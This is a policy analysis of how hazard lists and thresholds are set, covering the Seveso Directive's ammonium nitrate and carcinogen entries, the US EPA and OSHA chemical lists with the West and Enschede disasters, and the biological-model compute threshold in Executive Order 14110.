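The lawmakers adopted 10/50 for rejects, extended the law to products below 80%, and lowered the limit for solutions from 90% to 80%. They kept the old quantities for sound fertiliser and technical-grade material, although proposals at the workshop would have reduced them to the oxidiser or even the explosives level. The sources explain only the 10/50, which matches the explosives category. The other quantities do follow the order of hazard, since porous technical-grade material is easier to detonate than dense fertiliser and has a lower threshold.

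### What the new entry changed

The new entry would have changed very little for the Toulouse factory. The site made 1,250 tonnes of ammonium nitrate granules a day and also stored ammonia and chlorine, so it would have had the same Seveso duties with or without a separate entry for rejects.

The stock was not hidden either, as the store had a permit. The failure lay more in how people assessed the danger. Wood and Duffield report that before Toulouse, operators and inspectors often excluded detonation, the worst accident, from their risk assessments. A lower threshold does not correct a safety report that omits detonation.

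The entry matters much more for a site that holds only rejects. Under Seveso II, a store like the one in Toulouse, standing alone, would probably have come under the 350/2,500 entry if the material was concentrated enough. It would have been outside the directive with 300 tonnes and lower-tier with 400. Under Note 16, either amount is at least six times the upper-tier quantity. Workshop participants heard that many sites with a potentially serious ammonium nitrate hazard were outside the directive or came under it only because of other substances.

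A separate entry also requires operators to distinguish rejects from sound product when they calculate their tier. This addresses the French finding that most sites had not identified the risk, but only if operators then ask why the rules for rejects are so strict.

### Degraded fertiliser on farms

Fertiliser can degrade or become contaminated after a farmer has bought it. Without an exception, a farmer with 10 tonnes of spoiled fertiliser might become a Seveso operator. The preamble to Directive 2003/105/EC therefore says that the law should not apply to end users' sites where spoiled fertiliser that met the specifications on delivery is kept temporarily before being removed for reprocessing or destruction.

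Note 16 takes the same approach by covering material that users are returning or have returned. Suppose a large farm has 60 tonnes of spoiled fertiliser awaiting collection. The farm stays outside the directive, but the reprocessing plant that receives the fertiliser becomes upper-tier. The fertiliser is just as dangerous on the farm as at the plant. The preamble gives no reason for treating the two sites differently, though one could be that a plant taking returns from many farms can accumulate a much larger heap.

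### Entries that depend on tests

A compound needs several entries when its grade, contamination or use changes the hazard so much that no single threshold suits every stock. If ammonium nitrate had only one entry, at 10/50 tonnes, it would cover any shop with 10 tonnes of sound bagged fertiliser. Dutch inspectors visited 300 such shops and 20 distribution centres after the Toulouse explosion and found no detonation hazards, although some owners lacked basic knowledge of the risks. Raising the entry to 1,250/5,000 tonnes would exclude a store with 400 tonnes of rejects.

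Parliament applied similar reasoning to potassium nitrate, another fertiliser ingredient. The European Parliament's *Recommendation for Second Reading* (2003) cites tests by a Dutch laboratory in which potassium nitrate granules did not qualify as an oxidiser, and proposes a higher quantity for granules than for crystals. The Council had rejected this because it found the supporting analysis insufficiently detailed, but the final directive has separate entries for the two forms. Because these entries apply by name, they might have covered fertilisers with no dangerous properties, but the Seveso Expert Group has since said that they cover only fertilisers with the same hazardous properties as pure potassium nitrate.

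A law that divides a substance into grades has to rely on whatever distinguishes them. For ammonium nitrate, this is a composition limit, a test result or, for rejected and returned material, a record of where the stock came from. All of these can be wrong or out of date. The Dutch inspectors found that factories paid too little attention to whether coating or blending a fertiliser could make it capable of self-sustaining decomposition, which would bring it under Note 13.

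Another weakness of the detonation test is that it gives only a pass or a fail. Experts at the workshop pointed out that the result does not show how close a product came to failing. Conference slides from the International Fertilizer Association (2006) warn that a negative result does not necessarily mean the material cannot detonate, because the outcome also depends on the test conditions and the strength of the initial shock. A warehouse heap is far wider than a test tube, and ammonium nitrate becomes more vulnerable to detonation as the heap grows.

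Authorities also can't always trust the paperwork. When the workshop met, not every member state required the detonation test, and the rules mostly relied on manufacturers and shippers to classify their own products. France required test results and checked a small number of shipments each year. These checks suggested that 10% or more of products did not conform, down from 20% five years earlier. Inspectors chose some of the shipments on suspicion, so the rate for all fertiliser may have been lower. Wood and Duffield note that a seller could quite easily attach the results for a good batch to a bad one. If a buyer then stored 400 tonnes of the bad batch as fertiliser grade, the site would appear to be outside the directive when it was really upper-tier.

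## How the listed carcinogens and their quantity were chosen

The 2003 directive that divided ammonium nitrate into four grades also added seven substances to the ten in the entry for carcinogens and raised the entry's quantity from 1 kilogram to 0.5/2 tonnes. The change came from a group of experts, Technical Working Group 8, and was not prompted by an accident. The group spent two and a half years on the list and published its reasons for each substance.

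### A list without criteria

Under Seveso II, a site with 1 kilogram of a listed carcinogen had both lower-tier and upper-tier duties. The working group traced the list and the quantity back to the first Seveso Directive, of 1982. Smeder writes in *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive* that the intention was to list carcinogens that are of particular concern after limited exposure or that persist in the environment, but that no scientific criteria existed for choosing them. Laboratories mostly tested for cancer to protect workers, who might breathe or touch a chemical for years, and those tests reveal little about the effects of a single accident.

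When the Council negotiated Seveso II, its members questioned both the choice of carcinogens and the 1 kilogram quantity. The Council asked the European Commission to examine the list with the member states and report by early 1999. The Commission published the resulting report, *Carcinogens in the Context of Council Directive 96/82/EC*, in April 2000. Most members of the working group came from national authorities, and others came from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the chemical company BASF and the oil industry body CONCAWE.

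### What the animal tests could show

Carcinogens differ in potency, the amount needed to cause a given effect, and the group noted differences of at least nine orders of magnitude in animal experiments. The group measured potency by T25, the daily dose that gives tumours to a quarter of the test animals over a lifetime, so a lower T25 means a more potent carcinogen. The EU's own carcinogen categories were of little help because they rank substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

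A major accident usually exposes people once, so the case for the entry depends heavily on whether a single exposure can cause cancer. The group was not certain that any known carcinogen could do this in people, but thought it reasonable not to exclude the possibility.

The group concentrated on highly potent carcinogens, and on moderately potent ones with some evidence of an effect from a single exposure. It also studied moderately potent carcinogens that the EU produced in large volumes. It screened 73 substances and examined 13 new candidates individually, along with compounds of four metals. The table gives its findings on the 13, most potent first.

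| Substance | T25 (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Evidence from one or a few exposures | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benzotrichloride | 0.02 | None cited | Add |
| 1,2-Dimethylhydrazine | 0.022 | Tumours in 22 of 28 rats after one dose | Add |
| Dimethyl sulphate | 0.05 | Tumours in 7 of 59 young rats whose mothers had one dose in pregnancy | Add |
| 1,2-Dibromo-3-chloropropane | 0.15 | None cited | Add |
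| Acrylamide | 0.64 | Tumours in mice after two weeks of dosing | Add |
| 2-Methylaziridine | About 0.8 | None | Leave out |
| Hydrazine | 1 | Benign nasal tumours in 3–5% of rats and hamsters after ten one-hour exposures | Add |
| Epichlorohydrin | Above 1 | Nasal tumours in 17 of 140 rats after 30 six-hour exposures | Leave out |
| Toluene-2,4-diamine | 1.3 | None; liver changes regressed after dosing stopped | Leave out |
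| 1,2-Dibromoethane | 2.5 | None cited | Add |
| Diethyl sulphate | About 3 | Tumours in 2 of 30 young rats whose mothers had one dose in pregnancy | Add |
| 4,4'-Diaminodiphenylmethane | 6.2 | No significant tumours in 20 rats after ten doses | Leave out |
| Diazomethane | Not calculated | Lung tumours in all mice after 12 exposures, and in 3 of 6 controls | Leave out |

The evidence is strongest for 1,2-dimethylhydrazine. Schiller and colleagues gave rats a single dose, about a third of the amount that kills half of rats. Within 18 months, 79% had tumours, compared with none of the 14 controls. The evidence for diethyl sulphate is much weaker. It comes from the offspring of three rats, and the group could not tell whether the experiment had included controls. The group still counted the result because tumours of the nervous system had been very rare in untreated rats.

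The group cited no single-exposure experiment for 1,2-dibromoethane. It inferred, perhaps correctly, that the substance should count as a single-exposure carcinogen because it damages genes and causes tumours in many organs.

### Where the group used its judgement

Neither high potency nor a large production volume was enough to put a substance on the list, because the group also wanted evidence that a single exposure might cause cancer. It regarded most of the metal compounds (of beryllium, cadmium, chromium and cobalt) as highly potent, but left them out because they seemed to cause cancer in people only after years of exposure at work. A large production volume was a reason to examine a substance. Europe made about 350,000 tonnes of toluene-2,4-diamine a year and at least 400,000 tonnes of 4,4'-diaminodiphenylmethane, but the group rejected both.

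The group also left out some substances because they were more likely to poison people than to give them cancer. It rejected 2-methylaziridine for this reason, since the directive already covered it as very toxic, at 5/20. It listed dimethyl sulphate, which was also very toxic, because there was some evidence from single exposures, although the group called part of that evidence unconvincing.

The decision on epichlorohydrin is harder to reconcile with the others. The group rejected it because its potency was not high and the directive already covered it as toxic, at 50/200. Both points also applied to hydrazine, which the group listed. It had some reason to treat the two differently, because hydrazine had caused tumours after fewer exposures and the closely related dimethylhydrazine had done so after one. But another group could reasonably have listed both or neither.

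A lack of industrial use counted against some substances but not others. The group excluded diazomethane partly because nobody manufactured it industrially, since laboratories made it where they needed it. But it added 1,2-dibromo-3-chloropropane, a pesticide it believed was no longer produced commercially anywhere in the world.

All ten existing carcinogens stayed on the list, including several that the EU had banned or that industry had almost stopped using. The group had found no clear evidence that any of them was harmless or much less potent than previously thought. It also feared that removing them would send the wrong signal and might encourage companies to use them again. The group therefore set a lower standard for keeping a substance than for adding one. For eight of the ten, the European Commission found no information on the effects of short exposure, which the list was meant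 to address. The evidence on 4-nitrodiphenyl was especially thin. In a test without controls, it caused bladder cancer in three of four dogs, while two other tests in dogs, at low doses, were negative.

### From 5/20 to 0.5/2 tonnes

The group concluded that it could not set the quantity on purely scientific grounds. One of its experts, T. Sanner of Norway, proposed using equivalence of harm, the principle that the threshold amounts of different substances should be able to cause about the same harm. His proposal led to quantities similar to those for very toxic substances, 5/20 tonnes. The group then lowered both figures tenfold, to 0.5/2 tonnes, because the public was concerned about carcinogens and, under the precautionary principle, because scientific data were incomplete.

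The report gives Sanner's result but not his calculation, and it does not explain why the reduction should be tenfold. A reader can still separate the estimate of harm from the allowance for caution. This is not possible for the threshold of 10^23 operations in Executive Order 14110, because it has no published derivation.

For some substances, the entry changed the default quantity only because of the allowance for caution. Dimethyl sulphate already had a default of 5/20 as a very toxic substance, so an entry based on equivalence of harm alone would have changed nothing. Diethyl sulphate, however, would probably have been outside the directive without an entry. The EU then classified it only as harmful when swallowed, inhaled or absorbed through the skin, which was too mild for the directive's toxicity categories.

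The group also applied the new carcinogens' quantities, 0.5 tonnes for the lower tier and 2 tonnes for the upper tier, to the ten older carcinogens, since these did not seem more hazardous. This raised their lower-tier quantity 500-fold and their upper-tier quantity 2,000-fold. The dioxin TCDD stayed at 1 kilogram because the group considered it much more dangerous. In the December 2001 memorandum that EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission welcomed the fact that some hospitals and research institutes would no longer fall under the directive after the increase. The list was never meant to cover them, but a laboratory could plausibly hold a kilogram of a listed carcinogen. Dimethylnitrosamine, for example, was by then used only in research.

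The entry gives the same quantity to substances of very different potency. Benzidine's T25 is 0.005, about 600 times lower than diethyl sulphate's, but the entry counts a tonne of each equally. Weighting the carcinogens by T25, much as the dioxin entry weights its compounds by toxicity, would have been difficult to defend, because T25 measures the effect of lifelong dosing and two of the ten older substances had too little data to calculate it.

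Other quantities in the annex also mix estimates of harm with compromise. According to Smeder, officials feared that applying the default quantities for toxic substances to methanol would cover too many sites. Some argued that methanol should count only as a flammable liquid, because people in an accident would inhale it rather than swallow it, and reference works described it as only mildly toxic by inhalation. The negotiators settled on 500/5,000, a tenth of the flammable-liquid figures. For toluene diisocyanate, used to make polyurethane foam, they kept the existing 10/100 because raising it to the default of 50/200 seemed politically impossible.

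### What changed after consultation

The Commission published a draft of the amendment online in April 2001, invited comments until 25 May and held a public meeting in Brussels on 31 May. It had initially intended to follow the group's recommendations on carcinogens. After the consultation and what it called further scientific evidence, it made two changes.

The first was to withdraw acrylamide, which industry uses mainly to make polyacrylamide. The Commission cited the balance of arguments about its potency and about whether one exposure could cause cancer. It added that the main concern in an accident would be damage to the nervous system, which the directive already addressed by covering acrylamide as a toxic substance. The working group had known about this damage but had treated it as a reason to list acrylamide. The Commission's reasoning is closer to the group's own rule that the quantity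 should depend on acute toxicity where poisoning is the greater danger. The withdrawal left acrylamide's thresholds at 50/200 instead of 0.5/2, 100 times higher than the group had wanted.

The second change was a minimum concentration of 5%. The group had proposed applying the same quantities to pure carcinogens and to mixtures. Under the rules on mixtures, the full weight of a solution with as little as 0.1% of a carcinogen would then have counted. This mattered most for hydrazine, a corrosion inhibitor for boilers that water treatment plants typically kept as a 1% solution. Half a tonne of that solution contains only 5 kilograms of hydrazine, but it would have made a plant lower-tier.

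The 5% floor excludes weaker solutions from the entry, though they can still fall under the directive if they belong to one of its hazard categories. Stronger solutions count at their full weight. The working group had heard that larger Austrian combustion plants kept up to 700 kilograms of hydrazine as a 15% solution. If that figure is the weight of the solution, only 105 kilograms of it is hydrazine, but all 700 kilograms count, which exceeds the lower-tier quantity of 500 kilograms. A 4% solution containing the same 105 kilograms of hydrazine would weigh about 2.6 tonnes and would not count under the entry. A weaker solution is generally less dangerous, so some difference in treatment is reasonable, but the floor makes the change abrupt.

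In explaining these changes, the Commission did not say who had argued for them or what the new evidence on acrylamide was. The European Parliament and Council adopted the amended entry in December 2003. Their preamble cites the Commission's studies as support for extending the list with "appropriate qualifying quantities", but does not mention that the quantity for the ten older substances had gone up. Seveso III kept the same list, quantities and 5% floor.

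### Carcinogens outside the review

The working group decided not to list polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds that includes some potent carcinogens. They occur as impurities in coal tar and oils, usually in such small amounts that cancer would not be the main concern in a fire, and operators would find it very hard to work out how much of each compound they had.

It also identified two problems its proposal did not solve, both involving substances that form during an accident. Some possible carcinogens had no EU classification because nobody deliberately made or imported them, and certain chemicals, such as polychlorophenols, could produce dioxins. TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso, had formed in an unwanted side reaction.

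The committee of national authorities had also told the group to skip any substance that already had an entry outside the carcinogen list. One was 4,4'-methylene bis(2-chloraniline), a curing agent for plastics. Its entry has a single upper-tier quantity of 10 kilograms and covers only the powder, because officials did not consider the pellets hazardous. Smeder reports that the substance was not considered potent enough for the carcinogen list but kept its existing quantity because member states were concerned about it.

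Under Seveso II, the quantity for this substance was 10 kilograms, ten times that for the listed carcinogens, which fitted the view that it was less potent. The listed carcinogens have since moved to an upper-tier quantity of 2 tonnes, so the supposedly less potent substance now has an upper-tier quantity 200 times lower than theirs. The nickel powders, which Smeder describes in the same terms, also have a stricter quantity than the listed carcinogens, at 1 tonne. Both reversals happened because the review changed the quantity for the listed carcinogens and left the others unchanged, not because of new findings about the substances.

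## What happens when a hazard is left off the list

Without its named entry in the Seveso directive, chlorine would still have a default threshold of 50/200 tonnes. Only a few substances, such as the nickel powders, would fall outside the directive if the EU deleted their names. In the United States, an unlisted substance usually has no threshold.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, is one of two federal agencies that run the main US programmes against chemical accidents. Its 1992 Process Safety Management standard covers a list of toxic and reactive chemicals, each with its own threshold. It also covers two broader classes of hazard, which are flammable gases and liquids in quantities of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, and the manufacture of explosives and pyrotechnics.

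The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding community through its Risk Management Program. A company with more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance in one process must assess the hazards, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and submit a plan covering all of this. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) named 77 toxic substances and 63 flammable ones, and also covered explosives that can detonate in one mass. EPA chose the flammable substances by flash point and boiling point, much as Seveso sorts liquids into categories. But EPA applied these criteria once and published the resulting names, so a new chemical with the same properties needs its own entry to be covered.

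Under the US Clean Air Act, anyone who handles an "extremely hazardous substance", listed or not and in any quantity, has a general duty to identify the hazards, run a safe facility and limit the consequences of a release. A Senate committee wrote that a release that killed or seriously injured people would create a presumption that the substance was extremely hazardous. That helps the government after an accident, but beforehand the operator has to work out whether the duty applies, and does not have to submit a plan that would tell the authorities about the site.

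Executive Order 14110 was structured more like the Seveso Directive, because a biological model not covered by the lower threshold could still meet the general threshold of 10^26 operations. In practice, few biological models would have met it, since even xTrimoPGLM-100B used less than a hundredth of that amount.

### How EPA chose its toxic chemicals

In 1990 Congress told EPA to list at least 100 substances and named 16 itself, including chlorine, phosgene and methyl isocyanate. For the other toxic chemicals, EPA started from 360 substances listed under an earlier emergency planning law and narrowed them down.

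The main test for that earlier list was acute toxicity. A chemical qualified if the dose that killed half the test animals was no more than 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight when swallowed, or 50 on the skin, or if the lethal concentration in air was no more than 0.5 milligrams per litre. EPA then kept only chemicals in commercial production that were gases or evaporated readily enough to drift off the site.

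For liquids, EPA measured this by vapour pressure, which is higher for liquids that evaporate more easily. It first proposed a minimum of 0.5 millimetres of mercury, roughly the value for toluene diisocyanate, one of the 16 chemicals Congress had named. Commenters objected that Congress had chosen that chemical because of accidents involving it, not because of its properties. EPA raised the minimum to 10 millimetres, a little over half the value for water, which removed 18 chemicals from the proposed list. One was benzotrichloride, a carcinogen that the EU later added to its own list. EPA was looking for chemicals that could injure people immediately and deliberately set aside harm from long exposure.

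EPA could also list a chemical because of its accident history. It proposed sulphuric acid for this reason, although the acid hardly evaporates. Commenters pointed out that some of the recorded vapour clouds came from oleum, a mixture of sulphuric acid and sulphur trioxide. EPA reviewed the records, agreed, and listed oleum instead. It also dropped phenol, parathion and nitrobenzene, because too few accidents with these chemicals had threatened people outside the site.

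A chemical could therefore get onto the list by being toxic, highly flammable or explosive. No separate test covered chemicals that are fairly harmless in a drum but react violently under other conditions.

### How EPA set the quantities

To set thresholds for the toxic chemicals, EPA ranked them by toxicity and by how readily they become airborne. The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*, which proposes the same method for Canada, gives the formula:

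ranking factor = IDLH / V

IDLH stands for "immediately dangerous to life and health". It is the highest airborne concentration, here in grams per cubic metre, that a person could escape from within 30 minutes without irreversible harm or symptoms that prevent escape. V measures how readily the chemical becomes airborne. A more dangerous chemical has a lower ranking factor and therefore a lower threshold.

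For a gas, V is 1, because all of it could become airborne. For a liquid, V is the estimated fraction of a spill that evaporates per minute:

V = 1.6 × M^0.67 / (T + 273)

M is the molecular weight and T is the boiling point in degrees Celsius. EPA derived this formula from a standard evaporation equation by assuming that every spill forms a pool 1 centimetre deep, has the density of water and is at its boiling point. Real spills differ, but the Government of Canada reproduces EPA's view that other conditions would not greatly change the order of the chemicals.

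Phosgene is a gas with an IDLH of 0.008, so its ranking factor is 0.008 / 1 = 0.008. Any substance with a factor below 0.01 gets the lowest threshold, 500 pounds.

Methyl isocyanate is a liquid with an IDLH of 0.047, a molecular weight of 57.05 and a boiling point of 39 °C. V is 1.6 × 57.05^0.67 / 312, or about 0.077, so roughly 8% of the pool evaporates each minute. The ranking factor is 0.047 / 0.077, or about 0.61. The official table lists 0.618, which comes from using an exponent of exactly two-thirds. Chemicals with a ranking factor between 0.3 and 1 have a threshold of 10,000 pounds.

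The table compares the results for six chemicals with their Seveso entries, using data from the Government of Canada. The tonnages are not strictly equivalent, because EPA's apply to the amount in one process and Seveso's apply to the amount in the whole establishment.

| Substance | Ranking factor | EPA threshold | Seveso entry (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phosgene | 0.008 | 500 lb (0.23 t) | 0.3/0.75 |
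| Fluorine | 0.039 | 1,000 lb (0.45 t) | 10/20 |
| Chlorine | 0.087 | 2,500 lb (1.1 t) | 10/25 |
| Boron trifluoride | 0.277 | 5,000 lb (2.3 t) | 5/20 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 0.348 | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) | 50/200 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 0.618 | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) | upper tier only: 0.15 |

The two laws differ most over methyl isocyanate. EPA gives it the same threshold as ammonia, while its Seveso quantity is more than 1,000 times lower than ammonia's upper-tier quantity. A formula keeps the quantities for similar chemicals consistent, but it reflects only the properties put into it. EPA's formula has no term for a reaction with water like the one that heated the methyl isocyanate at Bhopal.

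The formula ranks substances but does not determine a safe amount of each. EPA says of the related thresholds for emergency planning that the ranking measures relative concern, not absolute risk. The agency had also tried to calculate quantities directly by modelling how a cloud would spread over 100 metres, but the results for moderate and extreme weather differed about 100-fold. It based the amounts on how chemicals are handled in practice, with 500 pounds representing a drum and 20,000 pounds a typical handling quantity. It then adjusted some thresholds for reactivity, use and other factors.

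OSHA's thresholds are often lower than EPA's. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* sets a threshold of 150 pounds for acrolein, while EPA's is 5,000 pounds. Commenters on EPA's list thought OSHA's thresholds should be lower because workers are closer to a release than the public.

### The 2002 study of reactive chemicals

Some chemicals decompose violently when they get too hot, and others are dangerous only in contact with another substance. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published a study of these reactive hazards.

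CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the Board identified 167 serious reactive incidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's standards covered. About 30% happened at sites that used chemicals in bulk, and most of the others at chemical manufacturers.

The sample was incomplete. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* notes that no comprehensive source of information on these incidents existed, which is one reason the study took two years. The lists clearly missed a large part of the problem, but the share doesn't show how many accidents a longer list would have prevented, because many of the incidents involved chemicals that the rules did cover.

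According to OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004), the information needed to prevent the incident was already documented and publicly available in over 90% of cases. Some companies evidently did not find it or did not act on it, and those whose chemicals were not on the lists had less reason to look.

ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board* reports that the Board found lists an inadequate way to regulate reactive hazards. It wanted regulators and industry to address combinations of chemicals and the conditions in a particular process. Categories only partly solve this problem. Seveso has categories for self-reactive substances, organic peroxides and substances that react dangerously with water, so it would cover some chemicals that the US lists miss. But a test on one substance reveals little about what happens when an operator mixes it with another or heats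 it in a reactor.

The Board asked EPA to extend its programme to reactive hazards. More than 23 years later, the recommendation was still open, according to comments the Board sent to EPA on 5 May 2026 (CSB, 2026). EPA had told the Board that it intended to review its list. In the meantime, the Board had investigated another accident, in a drying process at the company Optima, that involved a reactive chemical on neither list. According to the consultancy Primatech, the Board believed the gap in coverage had contributed to the accident.

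### West, Texas

In 2013, fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate exploded at a depot in the town of West, Texas. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reports 15 deaths, including three members of the public, and more than 260 injuries. The blast damaged over 350 homes and three schools. An apartment complex stood about 140 metres from the explosion and a nursing home about 180 metres away.

Neither federal list covered the fertiliser. An undated copy of OSHA's list has no entry for ammonium nitrate between ammonia solutions and ammonium perchlorate. Ammonium nitrate did not meet EPA's listing criteria because it is a solid that does not evaporate or burn, and the fertiliser grade did not count as a mass-detonating explosive. EPA had no equivalent of Seveso's category for oxidising solids, and its list did not name any grades of ammonium nitrate.

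After its investigation, the Board recommended that EPA add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to the list "at an appropriate threshold quantity". It also asked for an analysis of off-site damage that takes account of how the material explodes. In a 2022 proposal, EPA called ammonium nitrate a priority for its review of the list. By May 2026, 13 years after the explosion, EPA had not added it and was proposing to relax other parts of the programme.

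The threshold would matter as much as the entry. The Seveso Directive lists fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate but sets its lower-tier threshold at 1,250 tonnes. If EPA copied that figure, a depot could hold many times the estimated 40 to 80 tonnes that detonated at Toulouse and still fall outside the programme.

EPA's list has also lost entries. When EPA proposed listing explosives in 1993, more than 100 commenters, mostly distributors and users, objected. EPA kept the entry in the final rule but later removed it, and CSB has since suggested relisting them. Congress made a further cut in 1999. According to EPA, the programme no longer covers flammable fuels that a site uses as fuel or a retailer sells as fuel.

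### Gaps between Seveso's categories

Note 5 to Annex I of the Seveso Directive covers substances, including waste, to which the EU's classification regulation does not apply. If such a substance could cause a major accident in the same way as a classified one, it provisionally goes into the most similar category or named entry. For example, chemical waste that is about as poisonous as a category 2 toxic substance would get thresholds of 50/200 tonnes.

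The note does not apply to a substance that the regulation covers but does not classify as hazardous. It also relies on someone recognising the similarity, which is less certain than finding a name on a list. And it cannot fix a category whose limits were badly chosen, which was the problem with fireworks.

On 13 May 2000, explosions at S.E. Fireworks in Enschede, the Netherlands, killed 22 people and injured almost 1,000. The company stored and assembled fireworks next to a residential area. Seveso II had categories for explosives and pyrotechnics, with quantities of 10/50 and 50/200 tonnes. But according to the Commission's memorandum, reproduced by EU Monitor, the company "could be judged not to come under the Seveso II Directive", despite its licence for a large amount of fireworks.

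The memorandum identifies two faults in the wording of Seveso II. First, the directive classified explosives by how easily they ignite rather than by what happens when they ignite, and it treated all pyrotechnics alike. Second, it didn't make clear whether the weight of fireworks meant the whole product or only the explosive material inside. With a threshold of 50 tonnes, a depot holding 120 tonnes of fireworks that contained 40 tonnes of explosive material would be lower-tier if the whole product counted, but outside the directive if only the explosive material did.

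The Commission instead proposed using the United Nations transport classification, which separates explosives that can detonate all at once from those that mainly present a fire hazard. The higher quantities would apply only to the second group, mostly consumer fireworks. Experts had recommended going further by setting quantities of 5/20 tonnes for the most dangerous explosives, but the Commission dropped this after consulting industry and studying the member states' impact assessments.

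Under Seveso III, the default thresholds are 10/50 for most explosives and 50/200 for the milder group. The operator counts the weight of the explosive material if it is known, and otherwise the weight of the whole product. The depot in the example would now be lower-tier unless its fireworks were in the milder group. Fireworks in the milder group move to 10/50 if the operator unpacks or repacks them, unless the operator can show that the hazard has not changed.

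Better categories might not have prevented the disaster. The Dutch inquiry questioned whether the company had kept to its licence and whether the authorities had enforced it. The Commission thought that Seveso duties should at least have helped limit the consequences, through emergency planning and controls on building nearby.

The cyanide spill at Baia Mare revealed a different kind of gap. The cyanide came from a pond of mining waste, and Seveso II excluded both mining and landfill. The mining exclusion could apply if such a pond counted as part of the mine, and the landfill exclusion could apply if it counted as a separate site. Either exclusion would apply regardless of how poisonous the contents were or which category they belonged to.

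### The case for lists

A list is easier to apply than a category. An operator can compare the names and weights in an inventory with the list's thresholds, and an inspector can repeat the check without a laboratory. A category requires someone to test or classify each substance first, and people may disagree about the result.

In 1994, EPA argued that listing every substance that might be dangerous in some circumstances was not feasible, and that a shorter list would focus effort on the greatest risks to the public. For mixtures, it rejected a more refined index partly because companies outside the chemical industry would find it hard to use. It also noted that listing a substance removes any doubt about whether the general duty applies to it.

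How much a list saves depends on what other laws require. Suppliers in the EU already have to classify their chemicals, so the Seveso Directive can use those classifications at little extra cost.

A list also saves effort only if someone keeps it up to date. EPA must review its list at least every five years, and anyone may petition for a change. But the petitioner has to prove that the substance meets the criteria, and the agency may take 18 months to respond. EPA warned that its list "is not a list of all substances that could be considered for accident prevention". Operators who check it and find no match know they have no duties under the programme, but their site may still be unsafe.

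The Enschede explosion showed that categories need updating too. The Commission proposed new explosives categories 19 months later, and they became law in 2003. EPA still had not added ammonium nitrate to its list 13 years after the West explosion. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of legal design from that of politics, but the EU had to correct the limits of an existing category, while EPA would have to add a hazard that its list had no place for.

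## The lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(b) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets a general compute threshold and a lower one for biological models in the same sentence. The general threshold applies to "any model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold is 10^23.

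The order's lower threshold for biological models has no explanatory notes. The order has a section of 33 definitions, including "omics" and "synthetic biology", but it doesn't define "primarily" or "biological sequence data". Seveso III, by contrast, has notes that explain its four ammonium nitrate entries with nitrogen percentages, limits on combustible matter and a detonation test.

### What the words cover

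"Primarily" most naturally means more than half, but the order does not specify how to measure the share. Suppose a developer collects 600 billion tokens of English text and 400 billion tokens of protein sequences, then trains a model on the text once and on the proteins twice. The protein sequences make up 40% of the data collected but 57% of the tokens processed in training. The model's threshold is 10^26 operations if the share is measured by data collected, and 10^23 if it is measured by tokens processed.

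Further training raises a similar problem. A developer might take a language model trained on text with 10^24 operations and spend another 10^22 training it on protein sequences. The total is above the 10^23 threshold, but about 99% of the operations went into text, so the model is outside the entry. If only the later training counts, the model is primarily biological but still outside the entry, because 10^22 is well below the threshold. Epoch AI points to a wider gap, since a large language model can learn from a great deal of biological data and stay outside the entry as long as that data is a minority of its training data.

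"Biological sequence data" clearly includes DNA, RNA and proteins written out as strings of letters. It is less clear whether the phrase includes protein structures, which are sets of positions in space. Microscope images and small drug-like molecules fall outside its ordinary meaning.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published staff comments on the order in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). One of the staff, Tim Fist, supported the order's biological entry because narrow biological models could help someone cause a lot of harm in the near term. His example was an experiment in which researchers took an AI system for finding drugs and ran it in reverse. The entry would not have covered that system, because it designed small molecules, including nerve agents, and did not work with DNA or proteins.

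The order is also somewhat unclear about how to count operations. Much of a model's training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Counting this as one operation rather than two gives half the total. A model with 1.5 × 10^23 operations by the higher count would have 7.5 × 10^22 by the lower one, and would fall below the threshold. The US Department of Commerce later proposed counting it as two.

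The thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The order required the Secretary to do this after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the conditions regularly. The Commerce Department alone could therefore have replaced 10^23, whereas changing a Seveso quantity requires lawmakers to amend the annex.

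### What a developer had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies that were developing the models or showed an intent to do so. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed its instructions to the Secretary, so in practice developers had to report only if Commerce asked for the information.

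A company above the threshold would have to report its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It would also have to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how it kept them secure, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance existed, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had carried out on four subjects:

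- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

Because the order required companies to submit the results of "any" tests, a company that had done none had nothing to submit. Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that the order did not require government approval before release and did not address what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. The duties therefore resembled the notification that every Seveso operator sends to the authority, and were much lighter than those of an upper-tier site.

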